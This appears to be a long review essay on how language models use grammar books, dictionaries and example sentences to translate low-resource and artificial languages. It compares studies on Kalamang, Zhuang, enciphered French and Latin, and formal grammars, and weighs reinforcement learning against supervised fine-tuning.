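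The judgements show more clearly how poor the translations are. One English sentence advises people to stay away from anyone shouting in a public place. After the model translated it into Kanuri and a speaker translated it back, it was about investigating where meetings are held. Back-translation introduces some errors itself (a native speaker's "toad" came back as "salamander"), but the native speakers' translations in the paper's examples still keep the general meaning. The aid sentences scored better than the dictionary sentences on chrF and accuracy but worse on fluency. The team suggests that the glossary helped by supplying whole phrases, which would make the meaning easier to convey without making the sentence sound natural.

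The researchers also use the linguist's results to argue that grammars themselves are a poor source for translation. They reason that if the model's only difficulty were with how grammars present information, a linguist should do much better, and theirs didn't. The comparison is less clear than this suggests, because with the same material as the linguist, the model scored 1.6 points lower on chrF, nearly four times the margin reported for either score. It caught up only when given the extracted sentences. The linguist never worked from those alone, so nobody knows how much the explanations helped him.

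### Two tests of older models

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Back to School*, tested GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, on 16 languages. Their prompts combined dictionary words, example sentences and a scanned grammar of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. When translating from English, the model did best with words and sentences alone in 12 languages, and with the grammar added in only three. When translating into English, it did best with the grammar added in six languages, four of which are among the five with the least material online. In Kalamang, adding the grammar lowered the chrF++ score from 41.9 to 37.3 in one direction and raised it from 27.6 to 34.8 in the other. The gains may come from the example sentences that the grammars still contained. The largest gain into English was in Natugu, where the score without the grammar was only 9.9, lower than with no reference material at all.

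Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, also tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models translated 50 sentences from Southern Quechua, spoken in Peru, into Spanish, and scored between about 0.15 and 0.66 on BLEURT. Adding translations of each word's parts raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.19 to 0.44, but adding grammar lessons raised it only to 0.23. When the researchers picked the material by hand to test whether the search program was at fault, GPT-3.5 scored 0.56 with the word parts and 0.24 with the grammar, so better searching helped it use vocabulary but not grammar. GPT-4o could already translate some Quechua and did best with no added material, at 0.66. Court and Elsner also read the translations and found that the worst ones were usually in fluent Spanish, so a reader couldn't tell that the meaning was wrong.

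### Where the results differ

Where the studies measure it, vocabulary makes the largest difference. They disagree about what explanations add once the model has words and examples:

| Translation | Explanations in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese into Zhuang | The one rule needed | +10.9 chrF++ |
| Zhuang into Chinese | The one rule needed | +6.7 chrF++ |
| Manchu into English | Excerpts for the forms in the sentence | −0.6 to +0.1 chrF |
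| English into Kanuri, dictionary sentences | The whole book | −1.5 chrF |
| English into Kanuri, aid sentences | The whole book | −0.9 chrF |
| English into 16 languages | The whole book | −3.6 chrF++ on average |
| 16 languages into English | The whole book | +1.8 chrF++ on average |

The amount of text explains part of the pattern, since a model that misses half the rules in 4,400 tokens is unlikely to do well with 300,000. But length can't explain the Manchu and Quechua results, because the models were given only selected excerpts, chosen by a program for Manchu and by a person for Quechua. Differences in model strength don't obviously explain the pattern either. GPT-4o made no use of the Manchu grammar, while Qwen-2.5-7B, with about seven billion weights, gained from the Zhuang rules.

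The choice of test sentences probably matters more. Every Zhuang item depends on its rule, and many are too short to contain much other difficulty. In a line from a soldier's diary, a reader who knows the words can often guess how they fit together, so a rule may be relevant without changing the translation. In the Quechua study, the researchers did choose sentences to illustrate points of grammar, but the grammar-only prompts didn't give GPT-3.5 most of the words. The Zhuang study therefore shows how much a rule can help under favourable conditions, while the results of the other studies are closer to what a user would gain in practice.

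Results may also depend on the language. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same way on three languages, asking it to translate 500 sentences from each grammar book into English. The prompt contained either rules that the same model had extracted from the book or whole sections of the grammar with up to two examples each.

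| Language | Zero-shot (chrF++) | Extracted rules | Whole sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 11.3 | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland | 22.3 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| Mandan, a Siouan language of the United States | 10.5 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar in the prompt helps most when the model doesn't know the language, or when it has to adapt to a particular dialect. That fits the Kalamang result but not the Mandan one, since Gemini knew no more Mandan than Kalamang and gained almost nothing from the grammar. Mandan packs much of a sentence into single long words, and the team had only 459 dictionary entries for it, against 2,558 for Kalamang. A model that can't recognise the parts of a word will struggle to apply grammar rules to them. The extracted rules also did worse than ordinary grammar sections in all three languages, so tidy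 formatting isn't enough, although the sections had the advantage of examples.

The results on step-by-step analysis are easier to reconcile, because in each case the models seem better at following an analysis than at producing one. GPT-4o did worse in Manchu when it had to write the analysis itself, whereas most models did better in Xibe and Chintang when linguists had already done it. The code rules fall in between, since they set out the steps for a type of sentence but leave the model to identify the subject and the other parts.

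## Rules without example sentences: artificial languages

The effect of grammar rules is hard to separate from that of vocabulary in a real language. Visser's explanations contain Kalamang words, the Zhuang rules introduce words that the word lists leave out, and a model may have seen some of either language in training. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by inventing a language. No model has seen it, and the researchers control its rules and can define one correct translation for each sentence, so they don't have to rely on chrF.

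Existing invented languages such as Esperanto are less suitable, because many of them borrow their words. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 21 invented languages. When translating into English, the open models averaged 35.2 on chrF++ for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 for those with made-up vocabulary. Interlingua's vocabulary is borrowed, so an English speaker can guess much of *Tote le esseres human nasce libere* without studying the language. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the score of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 9.8 points for the made-up vocabularies and by 5.1 for the borrowed ones.

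### One grammar for two languages

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Jackson Petty, Jaulie Goe and Tal Linzen generate both languages from scratch, so neither the source nor the target is familiar to the model. The prompt contains a formal grammar instead of a book, and no example sentences.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing a symbol with words or other symbols. It starts from the symbol S, for "sentence", and ends when only words are left. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol wherever the symbol appears. In a synchronous context-free grammar, each rule has two right-hand sides, one for each language:

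A → ⟨α, β⟩

Here α and β are sequences of words and symbols. Each symbol in α is paired with one in β, possibly in a different position, and any rule that replaces one must also replace the other. Programmers use these grammars in compilers, which translate programming languages. *Synchronous Context-Free Grammars and Optimal Linear Parsing Strategies* (2013) describes their later use in translating between natural languages.

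Petty and colleagues illustrate this with five rules for a fragment of English and Japanese. NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and VB for verb. The table shows the rules applied one at a time.

| Rule | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩ | NP VP | NP VP |
| NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩ | I VP | watashi wa VP |
| VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩ | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩ | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
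| NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩ | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

The third rule moves the verb to the end in Japanese, and the others keep the English order. To translate, a model has to work out which rules produce the English sentence and then apply the Japanese half of each. A Japanese speaker could also put *hako wo* first or leave out *watashi wa*, but under this grammar the sentence has only one correct translation.

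The test grammars work the same way with made-up words. In the published sample prompt, the sentence to translate is *sirlob rofxew livhuj*, in which one named person acts on another. The word pairs are *sirlob*–*zatpuj*, *rofxew*–*tuvrol* and *livhuj*–*vacfaq*. The target language puts the object first and the subject last, so the correct answer is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. A model that only replaced each word would write *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*, which swaps the subject and object. The prompt explains the notation and lets the model reason at any length before giving a final answer.

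### Grammar size and sentence length

The researchers set out to test grammars of 25 to nearly 10,000 rules and sentences of 3 to 50 words. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Google's Gemma 3, a family of small open models. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the grammar's translation exactly. In the main test, the verb came between subject and object in the source language, as in English, and last in the target language, as in Kalamang.

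| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% | 99.7 |
| 117 | 97.9% | 99.8 | 94.6% | 99.4 |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% | 94.0 |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% | 65.3 |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 95.2 | 2.9% | 49.5 |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% | 44.3 |

Petty and colleagues count every word pair as a rule, so a "larger grammar" here may contain no more grammar than a small one. Their sample has 57 rules: 26 that build phrases, 11 for pronouns, articles and the like, and 20 for nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. Every size in the main test is 37 plus a round number such as 20, 80, 800 or 4,000, so the first two groups, 37 rules in all, almost certainly stayed the same while only the word list grew. If so, the fall in accuracy measures how well a model finds words in a long list, and is weak evidence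 of how it would cope with a more complicated grammar. The Kalamang word list, with 3,813 entries, is about as long as the one in the 4,037-rule grammar, where GPT-5 still got three in four sentences exactly right.

Accuracy also fell as sentences got longer. Across all grammar sizes, GPT-5 got 95.0 per cent of the shortest sentences right, which average 5.5 words, and 73.4 per cent of the longest, which average 36.5. Exact-match scoring would produce much of this decline even if long sentences were no harder word for word. A model that mistranslated one word in a hundred at random would get about 95 per cent of 5.5-word sentences right and 69 per cent of 36.5-word ones.

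In theory, long sentences could be much harder than that. *RELIC* (2025), a test in which models judge whether a string fits a formal grammar, notes that standard parsing methods take time that grows with the number of rules and with the cube of the string's length. A sentence 6.6 times as long could therefore take nearly 300 times as long to parse. GPT-5's results fall much less steeply, perhaps because these grammars are simple enough to follow from left to right.

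### Word order, agreement and script

Word order is the best test of whether a model uses the structural rules. When source and target have the same order, replacing each word is enough. When the orders differ, it isn't. These are the percentages of exact matches with the smallest grammars in the word-order test:

| Model | Same order | Verb last | Object first, subject last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
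| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.2 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Petty and colleagues' conclusion that word order has a negligible effect holds for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which evidently follow the reordering rules. However, GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, usually found the right words but seldom reordered them, and Gemma 3 12B never produced a fully correct reordered sentence. The ability to apply a written rule therefore depends heavily on the model, and a finding about one model may not hold for a stronger one.

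Agreement, where the verb changes form to match its subject, seems to have a much larger effect. With the smallest grammars, GPT-5 got 99.6 per cent of sentences right when neither language had agreement, but only 40 to 45 per cent when one or both had it. The researchers say the hardest case is translating from a language without agreement into one with it. In that case, each source verb has several possible translations, and the researchers count any of them as correct, even one whose ending doesn't match the subject.

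These figures probably overstate the difficulty. Even with about 25 rules in the prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both scored 40.0 per cent when only the source language had agreement, a case where the model only has to ignore an ending. Their scores were also identical at the next three sizes. Two models that differ so much in the main test would be unlikely to fail equally often if the task were hard for them. It is more likely that something in the grammars or the scoring limits the score.

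Results from different parts of the study are also hard to compare. At about 8,000 rules, GPT-5 scored 48.7 per cent in the main test but 21.2 per cent in the word-order test, even with the same two word orders and alphabet. Both scores seem to be based on 240 sentences, too many for the random choice of sentences to explain such a gap. Some grammars may contain words that are easier to confuse.

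In the test of writing systems, the source language uses Latin letters and only the target language's script changes. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 got about 69 per cent of sentences right in Latin script, 63 per cent in Cyrillic and 64 per cent in ordinary Hebrew. When the Hebrew included vowel points, the small marks that show how a word sounds, every model scored 0 per cent at every size and length. Petty and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar character sequences, which a model has difficulty reproducing even when it can copy them from the prompt.

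That is plausible, since pointed Hebrew is rare online. But GPT-5 got 99.6 per cent right without the points at the same small grammar size, so complete failure is surprising. Part of the cause could be the scoring. A computer can store the marks on a Hebrew letter in different orders that look the same on screen, and an exact-match program will reject a correct answer whose marks are in a different order from the reference unless it first converts both texts to a standard form. Kalamang uses the Latin alphabet, so this problem doesn't affect it.

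### The errors, and how overlap scores hide them

In most of its mistakes, GPT-5 picks a wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaves a source word untranslated or omits a word. In the script test it also invents words and mixes alphabets. One Cyrillic answer contained a letter from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With the largest grammar in the main test, about 14 per cent of GPT-5's wrong answers had all the right words in the wrong order. For GPT-5-mini with 837 rules, the share was over half.

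Overlap scores show little of this. Between the smallest and the largest grammar, GPT-5's exact matches fell by 48 percentage points, but its chrF++ score fell by only 9. In the main test, Gemma 3 12B scored 76.5 on chrF++ with the smallest grammar but got no sentence right. A third of its answers contained exactly the right words in the wrong order, so they shared most of their letters with the correct translation. The gap between chrF++ and exact match also tends to widen as the task gets harder, which makes chrF++ least reliable for languages that a model can barely translate.

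Exact match is too strict, because it scores a 30-word sentence with one wrong word the same as an empty answer. In a natural language, chrF++ also penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference, so a Kalamang score can't be converted into a percentage of correct sentences. But with the largest artificial grammar, GPT-5-mini got only 1.3 per cent of sentences right while scoring 44.3 on chrF++, which would be a respectable result in Kalamang.

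### Does this contradict the Kalamang result?

Petty and colleagues say that their results temper Aycock and colleagues' finding about Kalamang, because models can use a description of a language without example sentences. The word-order test gives limited support for this. GPT-5 could learn where the verb belongs only from the rules, and it almost always placed the verb correctly when the word list was short.

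But Aycock and colleagues asked what explanations add once a model has examples, and the prompts for the artificial languages contain no examples. Their finding that explanations add little or nothing in Kalamang is compatible with GPT-5 following 26 formal rules. A test of whether formal rules add anything to examples would compare a model's scores when it is given the grammar alone, sentence pairs alone, and both. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look at how rules and examples interact.

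The materials also differ a great deal. Unlike Visser's book, the formal grammar lists every word in the sentence, pairs it with its translation and leaves nothing unclear. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on one part of the task, applying clean symbolic rules. GPT-5 is also much newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash and could reason before answering, whereas Aycock and colleagues asked for the translation first. Any of these differences could explain why rules helped in one study but not the other.

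Limited evidence suggests that the rules needn't be formal. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in ordinary prose, without sample outputs, and designed the rules to conflict with familiar patterns of text. They collected 50 answers per rule from each of five model set-ups. Some answers matched a complicated translation key exactly, but many did not, and results varied widely between models. The researchers wanted to show that models can follow such rules at all, so this preliminary study doesn't establish how reliably they do it.

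### French and Latin in disguise

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, come closer to the Kalamang question because they compare a grammar's examples alone with the same examples plus explanations. They made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, and adapted Wikipedia's pages on the two languages into short grammar books.

The cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, consistently within each language, so regular endings stay regular. In French, nouns ending in *-eu* usually form their plural with *-x*, so *jeu*, 'game', becomes *jeux*, but *pneu*, 'tyre', is an exception and takes *-s*. In one disguised version, the plural of *kqém* is *kqémqo* and the plural of *wéléqém* is *wéléqémwe*. For half of the French items, the researchers also reversed the letters of the whole sentence, which turns suffixes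 into prefixes and puts the last word first. They rewrote the grammar to match. Each of the 1,400 test items has its own cipher, so a model can't carry words over from one to the next.

To translate 'the confessions', a model gets a disguised dictionary entry for *aveu*. It has to identify the *-eu* ending, check the word against the listed exceptions, add the disguised *-x* and put the right article in front. A single wrong letter makes the answer wrong. A misplaced French adjective earns half credit, and for Latin, where word order is fairly free, only the words have to match.

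OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received the dictionary entries it needed, along with either the relevant grammar excerpts, which contain explanations and translated examples, or only the examples from those excerpts. The table gives the percentages of correct translations into the disguised languages when the model reasoned in writing first. The last column is for a version that the researchers fine-tuned.

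| What the item requires | Examples only | Whole excerpts | Whole excerpts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French plural nouns | 15.0 | 66.0 | 98.0 |
| The same, with masculine adjectives | 2.5 | 31.0 | 95.0 |
| The same, with feminine adjectives | 0.0 | 3.0 | 91.0 |
| French verb forms | 6.0 | 20.0 | 76.0 |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0.0 | 8.0 | 91.0 |
| Participle agreement and plural nouns | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
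| Latin verbs, subjects and objects | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of all 14 types of item | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the explanations helped a lot with plural nouns but hardly at all with items that combined several rules. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so a feminine plural takes one more step than a masculine one, and that step lowered the score from 31 to 3 per cent. The model did better when translating into English, averaging 22.8 per cent with the examples and 32.4 per cent with the whole excerpts.

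Marmonier and colleagues call this the first clear evidence that language models can learn a language from explanations. It is better evidence than the results with formal grammars, because the explanations are in prose and the comparison holds the examples constant. Most of the dictionary words appear nowhere in the excerpts, so the model usually couldn't copy the form it needed. Exact scoring also counts a wrong plural ending as an error, while the same mistake would barely change a chrF++ score. Such small effects of grammar may have gone undetected in the Kalamang experiments.

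The examples were at a disadvantage, however, because each excerpt contains only a few, and the explanations add tables of endings and lists of exceptions that the examples don't cover. A model given only the examples often had no way to find the right answer. With 1,200 sentences, as in Kalamang, it might have worked out many of the endings itself. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini can learn from explanations what the examples leave out, but not that it learns better from explanations than from plenty of examples.

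The disguise also hides the words better than it hides the grammar. Marmonier and colleagues checked that several stronger models couldn't break the cipher, but the explanations stay in English. A model could easily associate French with a description of a language that has two genders and in which exactly seven nouns of one type, including 'knee', have an irregular plural. It would still need the prompt to find the disguised endings, but it might already have learned the rule in training.

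### Training on worked reasoning

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 5,100 items from the disguised French languages to test whether a model could learn to use explanations better. Most items included written reasoning with steps for looking up the word, finding the rule, applying it and giving the translation. The training started with plural nouns and progressed to combinations of verbs, adjectives and participles. The researchers used new ciphers and paraphrased grammar excerpts throughout so that the model couldn't memorise the test.

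On the French items, the average for translation into the disguised languages rose from 13.0 to 87.7 per cent. The model needed the explanations for this, since its average over all items stayed below 2 per cent when it had only the examples. Writing out the steps also helped, raising the average over all items from 34.9 per cent, when the model had to answer at once, to 62.9 per cent. Practice probably accounts for some of that difference, because only about one training item in eleven asked for an immediate answer.

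Gains in translation into English are harder to interpret. When the model had only dictionary entries and answered without reasoning, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on plural nouns from zero to 81 per cent. The model had presumably learned that the answer to such items is always 'the' followed by a plural.

Training didn't improve translation at all for Latin, which the researchers had left out of the training to see whether the skill would transfer. Translation into disguised Latin averaged under 1 per cent before and after training. For translation from Latin into English, the average over all the prompts fell from 10.3 to 1.3 per cent. Unlike French, Latin marks subjects and objects with noun endings, so a model has to use a part of the grammar that the training never covered. The model seems to have learned to apply French rules in any disguise, but not to work from an unfamiliar grammar.

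Versions saved during training show the same limit within French. After five of the seven stages, the model could handle most combinations of verbs, nouns and adjectives, but it got every item with participle agreement wrong. It began to get these right only when the training included the rule. Skill did carry over from hard items to easier ones. A version trained only on two of the more complicated types got 92 per cent of the plain plural nouns right.

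These results come from one small model, which received exactly the dictionary entries it needed, whereas the models translating Kalamang had to search for words. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that imitating worked solutions is part of the problem, since the versions with the least training did best on Latin. They suggest disguising a wider range of languages and trying other training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

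## Training a model to use reference material

Marmonier and colleagues suggested using a wider range of languages and reinforcement learning, and Šnajdr and colleagues try both on real languages. They train a small model to translate from prompts that contain dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, then test it on languages it wasn't trained on. Memorising the training languages helps little on this test. A model that has learned more generally to look words up and follow examples should do better in any language with a dictionary and a few translated sentences.

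### Languages and prompts

The training set has 23,587 sentence pairs. About 59 per cent pair German with four written varieties of Romansh, a Romance language of Switzerland. The rest pair English with seven languages, including Japhug in China and Ulwa in Papua New Guinea, whose example sentences the researchers extracted from grammar books. They left out all Kalamang pairs.

For each sentence, a program assembles a separate prompt:

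1. a short description of the language, for instance that Kalamang is Papuan and belongs to eastern Indonesia
2. the sentence and the language to translate it into
3. two dictionary entries for each word of the sentence
4. up to five translated sentences that contain similar words
5. two passages from a grammar, where one is available
6. a request to reason step by step and then put the translation in a box.

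The program picks the dictionary entries, examples and passages using longest common subsequence, the letter-matching method that Tanzer's team used. A typical prompt has 20 to 34 dictionary entries and about 2,800 tokens of grammar. The prompt is therefore far shorter than a whole book, but the model depends on the program finding the right material.

The seven grammar-book languages lacked adequate dictionaries, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write entries from the sentence pairs and grammar excerpts. No speaker of these languages checked the entries. The researchers tried two versions for each language and translation direction and kept the one that led to higher chrF scores. The entries may contain errors, but because GPT-5 mini drew on the sentence pairs, they may also fit the training sentences better than a real dictionary would. For Kalamang, the prompts use the benchmark's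 own word list.

### Rewarding the better answers

The researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each next word partly at random. A program takes the translation from each box, computes its chrF score against the reference and divides by 100. An answer with no readable translation scores zero. The program then compares each answer with its group:

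advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here is a group of four with invented scores. Their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation about 0.18.

| Invented answer | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up every word and follows an example's word order | 0.70 | +0.25 | +1.39 |
| Looks up every word but gets the order wrong | 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.28 |
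| Looks up half the words | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Ignores the material and guesses | 0.20 | −0.25 | −1.39 |

Training then adjusts the weights to make the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. To limit the change, it caps the effect of a shift in any word's probability within an update and penalises drifting far from the original model. The score depends only on the translation, but the adjustment also applies to the reasoning before it. If looking up every word tends to produce better translations, the model will do so more often, even without being told to.

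*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. Exact ties should be rare with chrF, which gives partial credit. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. For example, invented scores of 0.41, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.39 would give the best answer an advantage of 1.41, slightly more than the answer scoring 0.70 received above, even if it was better by only a letter or two.

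For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference translations.

### Results on seen and unseen languages

The main model is Qwen3-4B-Base. Each cell below gives the model's chrF score first with only the language description and the instruction, then with the full prompt.

| Translation | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
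|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties in training, into German | 21.5 → 34.1 | 46.4 → 60.2 | 30.5 → 51.6 |
| Other Romansh varieties, into German | 24.1 → 32.0 | 42.4 → 54.6 | 36.9 → 47.9 |
| English into Kalamang | 14.7 → 25.6 | 13.6 → 28.6 | 16.9 → 34.6 |
| English into Dinka | 14.5 → 16.1 | 10.8 → 5.1 | 6.4 → 22.9 |
| English into Wolof | 13.0 → 15.1 | 4.7 → 4.8 | 10.3 → 22.5 |
| English into Guarani | 12.6 → 17.3 | 20.8 → 6.4 | 18.6 → 26.8 |
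| English into Kachin | 12.0 → 17.7 | 18.3 → 1.3 | 7.5 → 27.2 |
| Average of the five unseen languages | 13.4 → 18.3 | 13.6 → 9.2 | 11.9 → 26.8 |

On the paper's scale of 0 to 1, the average scores for the unseen languages with the full prompt are 0.27 for reinforcement learning, 0.18 for the untrained model and 0.09 for supervised fine-tuning. The ranking is the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with scores of 0.24, 0.14 and 0.09. On Romansh, supervised fine-tuning scores 7 to 9 points higher.

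"Unseen" means absent from this training. Qwen had very probably been trained on some Guarani before, and the test sentences for the four languages other than Kalamang come from Hus and Anastasopoulos, who published them in 2024. Šnajdr and colleagues say all five languages belong to families absent from the training, but their list puts Wolof in the same family as Gyeli and Kachin in the same family as Japhug, and the training included both Gyeli and Japhug. These relationships are too distant to have helped much. The "other" Romansh varieties are a less strict test, because the training set includes Tuatschin, a dialect of one of them, Sursilvan.

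Supervised fine-tuning does well on Romansh because it gives the model the correct answer word by word. The same words recur across thousands of sentences, so the model can store them in its weights. The fine-tuned model still scores 46.4 with no material in the prompt, compared with 30.5 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning provides only one number per answer and can reinforce only what the model has already written. A model that hasn't learned the Ulwa word for 'canoe' is unlikely to write it without copying it from the prompt, so the answers that score well tend to be those that used the prompt. Rewarding these answers trains a habit of using the prompt, which is just as useful in Kalamang.

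Šnajdr and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's ability to use a prompt in an unfamiliar language. This doesn't fit the Kalamang results, where the fine-tuned model gained 15 points from the material, more than the untrained model did, and ended 3 points ahead of it. The fine-tuned model's average is low because of the other four languages, where the material made no difference or made the translations much worse. Even wild guesses usually share more letters with the reference than the Kachin score of 1.3 reflects, so perhaps most of those answers were empty, unreadable or not attempts at Kachin at all. The paper lists no grammar source for these four languages, so their prompts may have differed from the Kalamang ones in ways that made the fine-tuned model perform worse. Reading a few of the Kachin answers would probably show what went wrong.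 In Kalamang, reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning by 6 points, about a third of its average lead.

The tests also don't separate the effect of practising a language from the effect of translation direction. All the Romansh tests are into German, which the model writes well, while all the tests on unseen languages in the table are from English into a language it can't write. The seven grammar-book languages were used only for training, so there is no score for writing a language the model had practised.

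### Was the comparison fair?

The two copies of the model differed in more than the training method. The reference is only a translation, so supervised fine-tuning taught the model to skip the reasoning that the prompt asks for, while reinforcement learning let it reason. Written reasoning had made a large difference to Marmonier and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times as high, so each step could change the weights more. Reinforcement learning had eight sampled answers per prompt to learn from, nearly 190,000 in all, while supervised fine-tuning had one reference per prompt.

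Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning can depend on the amount of data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), whose experiments included visual navigation, is associated with the idea that it does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning transferred less well than reinforcement learning when it had one worked answer per problem, but about equally well when it had as many answers as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 including wrong ones. Reinforcement learning was still useful, because the best mixture of data came mostly from a model that had already gone through it. The result suggests that a fairer comparison for Šnajdr and colleagues' model would be a copy fine-tuned on many sampled answers with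 their reasoning.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also make a model rely more on its prompt. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions with eight documents in the prompt. Models trained with more documents from the right subject later did better with helpful documents and worse without any. The test questions came from the same subjects as the training questions, so this doesn't show that the reliance on the prompt would carry over to a new language.

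### Which parts of the prompt help

To see which parts of the prompt the model uses, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with some parts removed. Each row below is a separately trained copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, tested with the same kinds of material it had in training.

| Material | Into Kalamang | Into English from Kalamang | Two seen Romansh varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 34.6 | 38.4 | 53.2 |
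| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 | 52.5 |
| Without examples | 27.3 | 29.3 | 52.2 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 | 41.5 |

The researchers rank the dictionary first and the examples second. For Kalamang, removing the dictionary lowers the score slightly more than removing the examples when translating into Kalamang, but the order reverses when translating into English. With at most 100 test sentences in each direction, gaps of one or two points between rows mean little. The examples clearly matter much more for Kalamang than for Romansh, perhaps because a model that can already process French and Italian hardly needs examples of Romansh sentence structure.

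Grammar passages add 1.5 points to the score for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 points for translation into English, which agrees with Aycock and colleagues' finding about explanations. Even the 1.5-point gain could come from chance differences between two training runs.

Another test mismatched the training and test prompts. These are the scores into Kalamang, with the untrained model added for comparison:

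| | Tested without material | Tested with material |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7 | 25.6 |
| Trained without material | 17.0 | 28 |
| Trained with material | 16.9 | 34.6 |

Having the reference material at test time matters most, adding 11 points even for the untrained model. Training without the material adds only about 2 points, whether or not the model has it at test time. That gain probably comes from general improvements, such as putting a readable answer in the box. Training with the material adds 9 points when the model has it at test time and 2 when it doesn't. So roughly 7 of the 9 points depend on having practised with reference material, which is the best evidence in the study that the model learned how to use such material rather than any Kalamang.

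The rewards during training show the same pattern. Without reference material, the average reward levelled off near 0.29 after about 50 of roughly 370 steps, while with the full prompt it reached 0.68. The model could improve little when the words it needed were in neither its weights nor its prompt.

### Finding a rule by its letters

The ablation is a poor test of whether grammar rules can help, because the program chooses passages by shared letters. To translate "The dog has bitten the fish" into Kalamang, the model needs the rule that *=at* goes at the end of the object phrase, but the spelling of "dog" or "fish" doesn't lead to that rule. A passage about fishing or animal names would be a better match. The method is even less selective if the program compares a word with a whole passage, because the matching letters can have gaps between them and almost any long English paragraph contains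 *f*, *i*, *s* and *h* in that order.

In Zhuang, including a random grammar rule in the prompt had almost no effect, while including the right one helped a lot. The small effect in Kalamang could mean that most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, or that the model couldn't use grammar at all. Running the same training with rules hand-picked for each sentence would distinguish between these explanations.

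*Reasoning over Grammar* comes close to this. Besides putting linguists' analyses of Xibe and Chintang sentences in the prompt, its researchers trained models to write such analyses themselves. Each prompt had the dictionary entries and the rules that apply to the sentence, so finding the rule was not the difficulty. These are Qwen3-8B's chrF scores from Chintang into English:

| Method | chrF |
|---|---|
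| Untrained | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned on translations only | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned on analyses and translations | 25.1 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 25.5 |
| Untrained, with the linguists' analysis in the prompt | 31.2 |

Across four models and both languages, reinforcement learning changed the chrF score by between −1.2 and +0.7 points. The models quickly learned to write what looked like analyses, but they linked the wrong words together and chose the wrong sense of ambiguous words. The researchers think the main obstacle may be a lack of knowledge about how to analyse these languages. The models also wrote only four or eight answers per prompt, which may be too few to include a correct analysis.

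That could explain why reinforcement learning did so much more for Šnajdr and colleagues. A small model will find the right dictionary entry in some of its eight attempts, and training can make it do so more often. But if none of the attempts analyses the sentence correctly, training has no correct analysis to reinforce.

### A reward that is also the test

Šnajdr and colleagues use chrF to both train and test the model. This favours reinforcement learning in the comparison, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the exact words of the reference rather than to raise its chrF score. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), an earlier study of reinforcement learning for translation, compared rewards for matching words, for meaning and for a mixture of the two. It found that the choice of reward affects both what a model gets better at and the style of its translations.

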